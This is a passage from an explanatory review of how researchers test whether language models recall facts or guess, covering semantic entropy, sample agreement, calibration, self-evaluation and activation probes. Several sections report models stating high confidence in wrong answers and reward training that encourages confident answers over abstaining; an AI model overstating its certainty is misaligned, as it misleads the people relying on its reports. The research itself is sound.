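| Six and four | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Ten different answers | −ln 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |

The last column is e to the power SE, which corresponds to the effective number of options in multiple-choice tests. Ten samples can't produce an SE above 2.30, so SE hardly separates a guess among 50 plausible answers from a guess among 365. SE also doesn't depend on which answer is right, so ten replies of "Vienna" score 0, just like ten replies of "New York".

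Grouping answers can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Farquhar and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four sets of factual questions without passages and one set of maths problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. Entropy without the grouping step averaged 0.691. The method is meant to catch wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers warned that the method would not help with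 errors a model makes consistently.

Those models are now old, but later tests found similar performance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and a newer Mistral 7B. Many earlier studies had counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the answer key, which agreed poorly with human grading. When a language model graded the answers instead, semantic entropy scored between 0.70 and 0.83 on three closed-book question sets. The scores of some rival methods dropped much more under the better grader, one from 0.85 to 0.58. However, simple measures of answer length did about as well as semantic entropy. The study also counted refusals as errors, which puts any consistency measure at a disadvantage, because a model that answers "I don't know" ten times is perfectly consistent.

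Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

### Agreement across samples, wordings and related questions

A tester can look for agreement in three places, and each rules out different kinds of guess.

| Where the answers agree | What this makes unlikely | What can still pass |
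|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one prompt | A guess spread over many answers | A favourite answer, a name cue, a misconception or an effect of the wording |
| Different wordings of the question | An answer that depends on the wording | A name cue or a misconception about the subject |
| Related questions, asked separately | Separate guesses that don't fit together | Guesses that all come from one cue, or deductions from one wrong answer |

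Repeated samples use the same prompt, so any accidental influence of its wording affects all of them. Given Cao and colleagues' "was born in" prompt, BERT tended to answer with the same few cities, whoever the person was. A hundred samples from that prompt would have agreed strongly without showing why. Sampling each of five wordings ten times gives fifty answers, but only five tests of whether the wording matters.

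Well-chosen related questions can expose a guess based on the subject's name, which rewording a question leaves in place. BERT took the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi for an Italian speaker. A model working from his surname could say that he spoke Italian, held Italian citizenship and was born in Italy. These answers fit together, but at least the first is wrong. It would be better to ask what language his films are in and who directed them, since his surname gives little help with the directors. Each question also needs a separate conversation, or the model can read its first answer and make the others fit.

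Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model doesn't know a fact either. Llama-3 contradicted itself about platypuses, and models failed many reversed questions, but they had probably stored the facts involved in both cases.

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can vary the options instead of the question. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) made 26 versions of each five-option medical question by shuffling, removing or replacing options. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points when a question counted only if the model answered every version correctly. The researchers treat this stricter score as a proxy for real knowledge. They argue that a guesser would need a success rate above 0.9999 to be fully consistent over ten trials. But a guesser who is right 90% of the time would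 still get all ten trials right on about 35% of questions (0.9¹⁰), and one who relies on a cue in the question may choose the same answer every time.

### Errors that repeat

Models can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled fifteen more answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54 for detecting these errors, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied.

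The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, since the researchers had selected errors where the model's answers didn't disagree. The frequency of these errors is more informative. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Checking for repeated answers therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so some of the self-consistent errors would probably have varied at a temperature of 1.

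Name cues are one likely cause. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), small models learned facts about invented people. A person's surname determined an attribute, such as birth city, with probability ρ; otherwise it was random. As ρ rose, methods that used the models' output probabilities or internal activations became much worse at detecting errors.

Repetition would also fail as a test of recall. At ρ = 0.9, a model that has learned the surname rule but nothing about a particular person will guess right at least 90% of the time, and it will repeat its wrong guesses just as consistently. Here, agreement between its answers would be good evidence that an answer is correct but no evidence that the model recalled it.

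Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models, with ten answers to each SimpleQA question. They measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The greater this overlap, the more often a model repeated its most common answer, and the researchers report that this held even when the answer was wrong. But overlap is only a rough measure of misleading associations, because a model also has more chances to learn a true fact about two things that appear together in many articles.

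A model can even repeat an error when it has stored the correct fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first collected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the questions again after an irrelevant introduction, and the model got some of them wrong. One introduction presented the user as a child with a big school project, and the other described a student taking a hard test that most people only partly pass.

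The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold for each measure where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest was at least as prone to such errors as a smaller model of the same family.

These errors fell on the same questions under both introductions more often than chance would predict. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 7–27%, compared with 3–11% for randomly chosen errors. (Overlap is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one.) The Bob version may partly have prompted the model to imitate a mediocre student, but the child version gives no such hint. The test for whether the model knew the answer in the first place is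 weaker, because six correct answers to one prompt are themselves only agreement across samples, and a stable heuristic guess would pass if it happened to be correct.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) defines delusions as wrong answers that a model gives with abnormally high confidence, and reports that they persist when the model is given evidence against them.

High agreement among a model's answers to a multiple-choice question can be almost no evidence that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from three versions of GPT-4.1. On GPQA-Diamond, the largest version gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the questions, so answers with high agreement were only slightly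 more likely to be right. A test with shuffled options showed that some of the agreement came from the position of the options.

On AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, agreement was a better guide to correctness for all three versions. Agreement may also be a useful guide for closed-book questions, since they too have many possible answers. But both tests require reasoning, and neither measures recall of a single fact.

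Asking a different model catches some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce on multiple-choice questions, which have only three wrong options each. Agreement between models is evidence about the answer, but it doesn't show where either model got it, because two models trained on similar text can learn the same surname rule.

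Long answers can also produce false agreement because each new claim is influenced by the model's earlier mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on those that began a run. For example, once a model has written that an obscure chemist studied in Vienna, it is more likely to name a Viennese employer. Asking about the employer in a new conversation would remove that influence.

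### Why thinking can make wrong answers agree

Models that think before answering are usually more accurate. In September 2026, Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested whether their answers are also more trustworthy when they agree across repeated attempts. The main comparison used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose thinking can be switched on or off without changing the parameters. The study also included two Olmo-3 and two Gemma-3 models as a wider check. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples in all.

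To measure how similar the wrong answers were, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem and nₐ is the number of those that give the particular answer a. Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong. If four of the six are the same and the other two are each unique, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. If the six form three pairs, C is 0.2.

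| Test | Answer format | Qwen3-8B: thinking off → on | Qwen3-32B: thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | Open | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | Open | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Four options | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with thinking on. Several of the differences are too uncertain to count alone, so the evidence is mainly that they all go in the same direction. The thinking versions also made errors on fewer and presumably harder problems, which could have distorted the comparison. When Althoubi kept only problems on which both versions made at least two errors, nine comparisons had enough data, and all nine differences were still in the same direction. Model size, training data and a preference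 for certain option positions can't explain the difference, because both versions had the same parameters.

The study measures this effect but does not establish its cause. One plausible explanation is that long reasoning removes random slips, such as errors in arithmetic, which lead to different wrong answers. The remaining mistakes are ones that many attempts share, such as misreading the problem in the most natural way. Althoubi also suggests that the reasoning commits the model to an answer before it starts writing it. Once several attempts have followed the same wrong argument, sampling the last few words adds hardly any variety.

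Thinking still reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement remained a useful signal, though slightly weaker. With thinking, its AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the 8B model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the 32B model. On the other four tests combined, it fell by about 0.06 for both models.

All five tests use maths or multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how far the result applies to closed-book facts. Thinking can recover stored facts, and Calderon and colleagues found that it made correct answers more consistent. But thinking could also lead a model to make the same inference from a surname every time, so either could explain why its answers agree more after thinking. Running the same comparison on facts from after the training cutoff would help separate the two explanations, since agreement on those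 facts could not come from recall.

### The guessing ceiling

Even a perfect measure of whether a model knows an answer would have an AUROC below 1 on a multiple-choice test, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates the limit using the same quantities as the correction for guessing, where a is the model's accuracy, c is the chance that a guess is right, and K = (a − c)/(1 − c) is the share of answers the model knows.

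AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one. A share K/a of the correct answers are known, and at best the signal ranks all of these above every wrong answer. The remaining share, (1 − K)c/a, are lucky guesses. The wrong answers are guesses too, and nothing in the model's output separates a blind guess that happened to be right from one that happened to be wrong. The signal therefore ranks a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time:

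AUROC ≤ K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a)

On a test with four options per question, a model with an accuracy of 0.70 has a K of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.60. Of every 100 questions, the model knows the answers to 60 and correctly guesses another 10. The ceiling is 0.60/0.70 + 0.10/1.40, or about 0.93.

The ceiling is lower for weaker models. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B, but by this calculation no signal could have scored above 0.735, because the model's accuracy was 0.386 and 53% of its correct answers were luck. Agreement stayed below the ceiling in all 16 combinations of model and multiple-choice test.

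The formula assumes that guesses succeed at the chance rate. If a model can rule out some options, its guesses succeed more often, but the limit still holds. Misleading options, however, can make the limit too low. Suppose the model with 70% accuracy knows all 70 of its correct answers and picks a tempting wrong option on the other 30 questions. None of its correct answers are lucky guesses, so a good signal could reach 1, although the formula gives 0.93.

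When a question has no answer options, the test format no longer fixes c. For the exact birthdays used to illustrate the correction for guessing, the ceiling on AUROC is above 0.99, so a low AUROC on such questions is due to the signal. The ceiling falls to 0.81 for questions where a name gives away the country.

Mixing easy and hard guesses breaks the formula in a more misleading way. Suppose a model has stored none of the facts in a test. Half the questions contain telling names, and the model guesses 90% of those and 10% of the others correctly. Overall, a and the average c are both 0.50, so K is 0 and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.50. But a signal that only reflects whether the name is telling would have an AUROC of 0.90. Agreement could easily be such a signal, because the model gives the same country every time for a telling name and a variety of countries for the other names. Within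 either half, the same signal would have an AUROC of 0.50.

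## Does a model's confidence show whether it knows?

Asking a question ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking it once. A tester can get a confidence figure with less computation by reading the probabilities behind a single answer or by asking the model how sure it is. The table shows four confidence signals, with made-up figures for the question of where delegates signed the 1961 convention.

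| Signal | How a tester gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.60 for "New" × 0.95 for "York" = 57% |
| Self-evaluation, or P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true" | 80% |
| Prediction of knowing, or P(IK), short for "I know" | Before the model answers, get it to predict whether it will be right | 65% |
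| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage | "90% sure" |

The four measures of confidence are computed differently, so they can all differ for the same model and fact. Stated confidence can be measured in any commercial model. The other measures usually require token probabilities or access to the model's parameters, which many companies don't share.

### What calibration measures

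A signal is well calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Here is an invented test of 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band b, and weight it by the band's share of the N answers:

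ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Every gap in the table is zero, so the ECE is 0. If the model had been 90% confident in all 100 answers, of which 66 were right, the ECE would have been 0.24.

Perfect calibration still doesn't show that the model recalled any particular answer. For the 20 answers at 50%, the model may have narrowed each question down to two candidates and picked one, so all ten correct answers were lucky guesses. Or it may have recalled ten facts and made up the other ten answers, with a signal of 50% for both. The table would be the same in either case. Even the answers at 90% could all be guesses. If 40 people have names that suggest their nationalities, a model could guess 36 of the nationalities correctly, and 90% would be the right confidence for each guess.

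A signal can also be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that was 66% confident in every answer, and right 66% of the time, would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, compared with 0.79 for the answers in the table. Something close to this happened in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026). On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, rescaling Llama 3.1 8B's confidence cut its ECE from 0.046 to 0.013, but the AUROC was 0.495. Another method had a much worse ECE of 0.242 but a better AUROC of 0.638. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) points out that rescaling can improve calibration but can't change the AUROC if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

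The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

### The probability of the answer or of its wording?

A token probability applies to one exact wording. Suppose a model gives "Vienna" a probability of 40%, "It was Vienna" 30% and "In Vienna" 20%. The model names Vienna 90% of the time, but no single reply has a probability above 40%. To recover the 90%, a tester has to sample replies and group them by meaning, as is done for semantic entropy. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the probabilities from question-answering models such as T5 poorly matched how often the models were right.

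One-word answers mostly avoid the wording problem. *Selective-LAMA* (Yoshikawa and Okazaki, 2023) used LAMA's fill-in-the-blank facts to test how well a word's probability predicts whether it is correct. BERT had similar accuracy on capitals (62%) and on the languages people spoke (65%). Its ten most probable answers about capitals were all correct, but four of its ten most probable answers about languages were wrong, including the top two. These were Latin for Adrianus Valerius, who spoke Dutch, and Arabic for Muhammad Ali, with a probability of about 56%. Both names suggest the wrong language, so a strong cue can produce a more confident answer than a stored fact does.

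Yoshikawa and Okazaki also tried subtracting the answer's log probability when a blank replaces the subject:

log P("Arabic" | "Muhammad Ali used to communicate in") − log P("Arabic" | "___ used to communicate in")

This lowers the score of answers that the sentence would prompt no matter who it was about. It worked better than the plain probability on LAMA's Wikipedia facts for one of the three models, RoBERTa. But like Dong and colleagues' score, it can't remove the effect of a name.

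### Asking a model to mark its own answer

The methods of having a model evaluate its own answers and predict whether it knows an answer go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team worked mostly with models that had only been pretrained, the largest with 52 billion parameters.

In the self-evaluation test, the model saw a question, one of its own answers, and the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gave to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was much better calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its answers before asking about one of them also helped. That version is partly a test of agreement,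 because the model can see whether the five answers match.

Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its dividing line between true and false, or that it may be overconfident about them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the second explanation. It compared a model's confidence in the same answer when it appeared as the model's own and when it appeared as a user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. The stored facts were the same in both cases, so the difference can't reflect what the model knows.

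### Predicting success before answering

To obtain P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained it on TriviaQA to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. They measured this share by having the model answer each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and separated questions the model got right more than half the time from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864.

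P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the Wikipedia article was added. But training on trivia carried over unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word.

A predictor like this could succeed just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers trained P(IK) for two models of the same size, A and B, that had learned from different text. They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

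| Questions | Average prediction from A | Average prediction from B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| 826 that only B got right | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model's predictions were only about six percentage points higher for the questions it could answer itself. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but much of the rest could reflect how hard the questions are in general.

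P(IK) also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, because its target is the share of correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about 75% of the time. The correct P(IK) is then 75%, even though the model used no knowledge of which numbers are composite.

Later work has not found one best signal. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports these Brier scores on TriviaQA:

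| | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| P(True) | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |

P(True) was the better signal for Olmo and worse than random numbers for Qwen. Stated confidence was hardly better than random for Olmo and good for gpt-oss. A tester therefore has to check a signal on the particular model before relying on it. (A probe on the models' activations did better than either signal on all three.)

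A model's predictions of its own success can be badly wrong on unfamiliar tasks. In November 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues gave 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). On average, the model predicted a 61.7% chance of resolving each one, and it resolved 10.3%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while a constant prediction of 10.3% would have scored 0.092. The conjectures had no published answers to recall, so the result is about predicting success at solving problems and doesn't show how well the model predicts its recall of facts.

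### Why pretraining calibrates a model and later training can undo it

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a model might become calibrated without being trained for it. They define confidence as the probability of the model's most likely answer after grouping replies by meaning. Suppose answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Pretraining rewards a model for giving the actual text a high probability, so the model would score better by moving some probability from its most likely answers to others. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during pretraining.

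The model can make the adjustment only if it can predict from the question how likely it is to give each answer. This is plausible for short factual answers but less so when the model must reason before answering. The experiments, which used four sets of questions and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, fit this account. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Models with post-training were not reliably calibrated in any of these answer styles.

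Calibration does not require recall. In LAMA, French is the right answer to 60% of the questions about native languages. A model that gave French a probability of 60% for every person would be perfectly calibrated on those questions without having stored anyone's language.

Post-training with rewards makes a model assign more probability to the replies that earn the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a 95–5 split between two options becomes about 76–24. The correction works because the training had mostly exaggerated the model's preferences, though Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier training might do damage that no temperature can repair. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Xie and colleagues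 found that fine-tuning on example answers tends to keep a model calibrated, whereas methods that optimise a reward lead to overconfidence.

Many developers now train models by rewarding correct final answers to problems that software can check. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, point out that the reward is the same whether the model reached the answer by sound reasoning or a lucky shortcut. They argue that this makes models answer confidently when they should decline. Their figures for a 14-billion-parameter model are mixed. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 59.5% to 49.9% when the prompt told it to abstain if necessary. Without that instruction, the share rose from 38.7% to 45.2%.

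### How confident models say they are

In May 2026, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested five commercial models on questions without options. Each model answered every question 50 times and added a percentage for its confidence. The researchers compared the average percentage with agreement, the share of replies that gave the model's most common answer. To avoid flattering the winning answer, they chose it from one half of the replies and measured its share in the other half. These are the results for SimpleQA's short factual questions:

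| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

If GPT-5.4 was overconfident in every band, its average stated confidence was about 85% for answers that were right 34% of the time. Some of these errors may be slightly too large, because the researchers counted a reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident. On PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.47.

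Agreement among a model's repeated answers had a lower error than its stated confidence in 12 of 15 comparisons, which covered two sets of factual questions and a set of expert-level questions. Claude was an exception on both factual sets. On SimpleQA, its most common answer made up about 84% of its replies but was right for only 48% of the questions. Its stated confidence was lower than that share and closer to its accuracy.

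A model's stated doubt is useful, but many errors come without it. Kim and colleagues compared ways of detecting wrong answers to closed-book questions. Methods that rely on verbal signals were best at flagging errors where the model expressed doubt at some point, and worst at flagging confabulations, the confident errors that no rewording corrects. Seven detectors based on various kinds of uncertainty missed, on average, half of the confabulations that remained when an instruction allowed the model to answer "I don't know".

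Tests on other kinds of question have also found stated confidence unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions, some with unknowable answers. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where models had evidence to work from, GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range averaged 98.5% confidence, but 82.9% were correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* asked six models to judge the age of a text's author. The models differed reliably in average confidence, but for five of the six, confidence either didn't help to identify correct answers or tended to be higher on wrong ones.

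### Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the confidence as well as the answer. Suppose a model is right with probability p and states a confidence of q. With the Brier score as the penalty, the expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected Brier penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, so overstating or understating its confidence doesn't help. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score in their benchmark for this reason, and a developer could use the same penalty in training. But p doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its answer. If it can correctly guess someone's nationality from their name 90% of the time, it should state 90% confidence, the same as for a fact it recalls correctly 90% of the time.

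Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, reward a yes/no judgement instead of a percentage. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that they could produce an answer. The study's version is the model's response to "Can you answer this question correctly?":

J = P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no))

They found that this judgement usually became less reliable when a model learned new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on trivia answers raised accuracy in all seven models they tested, but the AUROC of J fell in six. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Causal tracing suggests a reason. Restoring hidden states about two-thirds of the way through the layers affected the judgement most, whereas Meng and colleagues had located stored facts in earlier layers. Fine-tuning on facts mainly changed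 the early and middle layers, so it may not have updated the judgement to reflect what the model had learned.

Their remedy teaches the facts and the judgement separately. In a final stage, the model writes some reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. The main rewards are:

| Question labelled as | Model's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | "Yes", then a correct answer | +2.0 |
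| Answerable | "Yes", then a wrong answer | −1.5 |
| Answerable | "No" | −1.0 |
| Unanswerable | "No", then a valid explanation | +0.5 |
| Unanswerable | "Yes", then a correct answer | −0.5 |
| Unanswerable | "Yes", then a wrong answer | −2.0 |

Unusually, the model loses half a point for correctly answering a question labeled as one it can't answer. This discourages lucky guesses, but only as far as the labels are right. The labels are based on whether the model answers correctly, so a question it usually gets right by a heuristic guess is still labeled answerable.

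On new trivia questions, the full training raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's judgement from 0.688 to 0.809. The model said yes to 43% of the questions it got wrong, down from 68%, but it also said no to 18% of the questions it could answer, up from 12%. An existing method reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, so the main benefit of the new training is that the judgement stays useful after the model learns new facts.

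### High confidence in answers that were always wrong

Fu and colleagues also tested what their trained judgement responds to. Qwen2.5-7B answered 5,000 trivia questions 16 times each, and the researchers kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 answers were wrong. They grouped these by the share of replies that gave the most common wrong answer:

| Share giving the same wrong answer | Questions | Average J |
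|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 840 | 0.41 |
| 20–40% | 178 | 0.49 |
| 40–60% | 71 | 0.57 |
| 60–80% | 29 | 0.59 |
| 80–100% | 31 | 0.81 |

J doubled as the wrong answers became more alike, although a signal that followed the chance of a correct answer would have been low in every row. This is probably because stable answers are usually right, so a judgement rewarded in training for predicting correctness can do well on most questions by responding to stability, or to something that goes with it. Such a judgement will fail on stable errors, which agreement between samples also misses. A tester therefore can't treat a high J and agreement among ten samples as two independent pieces of evidence.

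The relationship is weaker than the averages suggest. Across individual questions, the rank correlation between J and agreement was only 0.24, and the top group has just 31 questions. Some of those 31 may be grading mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, or the grader keeps rejecting a valid answer, a fact the model recalls every time is counted as a perfectly stable error, even though a high J is justified. Checking the 31 answers by hand would show how many are grading mistakes.

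A second experiment is harder to explain by grading. The researchers put a short text before each of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer:

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related, true sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
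| Related, false sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

False sentences on the topic produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. Unrelated words cut J by more than two-thirds, although accuracy rose slightly. J seems to depend on how much relevant-looking material is available, whether or not it is true. That would also explain confidence about familiar names such as Andrej Karpathy's. It resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's view that people infer that they know something from how much comes to mind.

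Fu and colleagues ran these tests only on the trained judgement, so the results can't show whether the training made it sensitive to such cues or whether the original model already was.

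## Can a reading of the model's activations separate recall from guessing?

Stated confidence and token probabilities come from a model's output. Anyone who has the model's parameters can also record its hidden states, or activations, while it processes a question. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these activations, such as whether the model will answer correctly. The model has to process the question only once, so using a probe takes much less computation than sampling ten answers.

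### How researchers build a probe

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest probes, mainly from 60,000 TriviaQA questions:

1. The model answers each question once, at temperature 0. The answer gets the label "correct" if it agrees with the answer key and "incorrect" if it doesn't.
2. The researchers record the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.
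3. They average the hidden states that came before correct answers (μ₁) and those that came before incorrect ones (μ₀). The difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀, is a direction in the space of hidden states.
4. A new hidden state h gets the score (h − μ)·w/‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that h lies further towards the "correct" side.
5. They try this on every second or fourth layer with 10,000 of the questions, keep the best layer, and test the probe on questions that they did not use to train it.

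A probe like this needs few examples. Training on 2,560 questions worked as well as training on more than 48,000.

Other probes use different tokens and labels. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had two models read finished statements, some true and some false. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small neural network on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. They labelled each statement by whether it was true, not by whether the model would have produced it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reported that information about truth is concentrated in specific tokens, and that hidden states may contain the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

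### What the usual label measures

Labeling answers as correct or incorrect groups lucky guesses with recalled facts, and recall failures with fabrications. Suppose a model's 100 answers consist of 40 recalled facts, 10 lucky guesses, 20 recall failures and 30 fabrications. A perfect test for stored facts would pick out the 40 recalled facts and the 20 recall failures. But as a predictor of correct answers, it would have an AUROC of only 0.70, because 20% of the correct answers have no stored fact behind them and 40% of the wrong ones do. A probe with a higher AUROC would therefore be worse than this test at detecting stored facts.

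Cencerrado and colleagues used open questions so that random guessing would have almost no effect, but educated guessing can still matter. One of their test sets contains questions about which country a city is in, and a model could guess that Hungerford is in England because the name sounds English. A probe trained to predict whether answers are correct should give that question a high score whether the model has stored the fact or can only guess it.

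### How well probes predict correct answers

The researchers compared their probe of the model's hidden states with a classifier given only the text of the question, and trained both on trivia. The table gives the text classifier's AUROC first and the probe's second.

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.83 |
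| People's birth years | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.88 |
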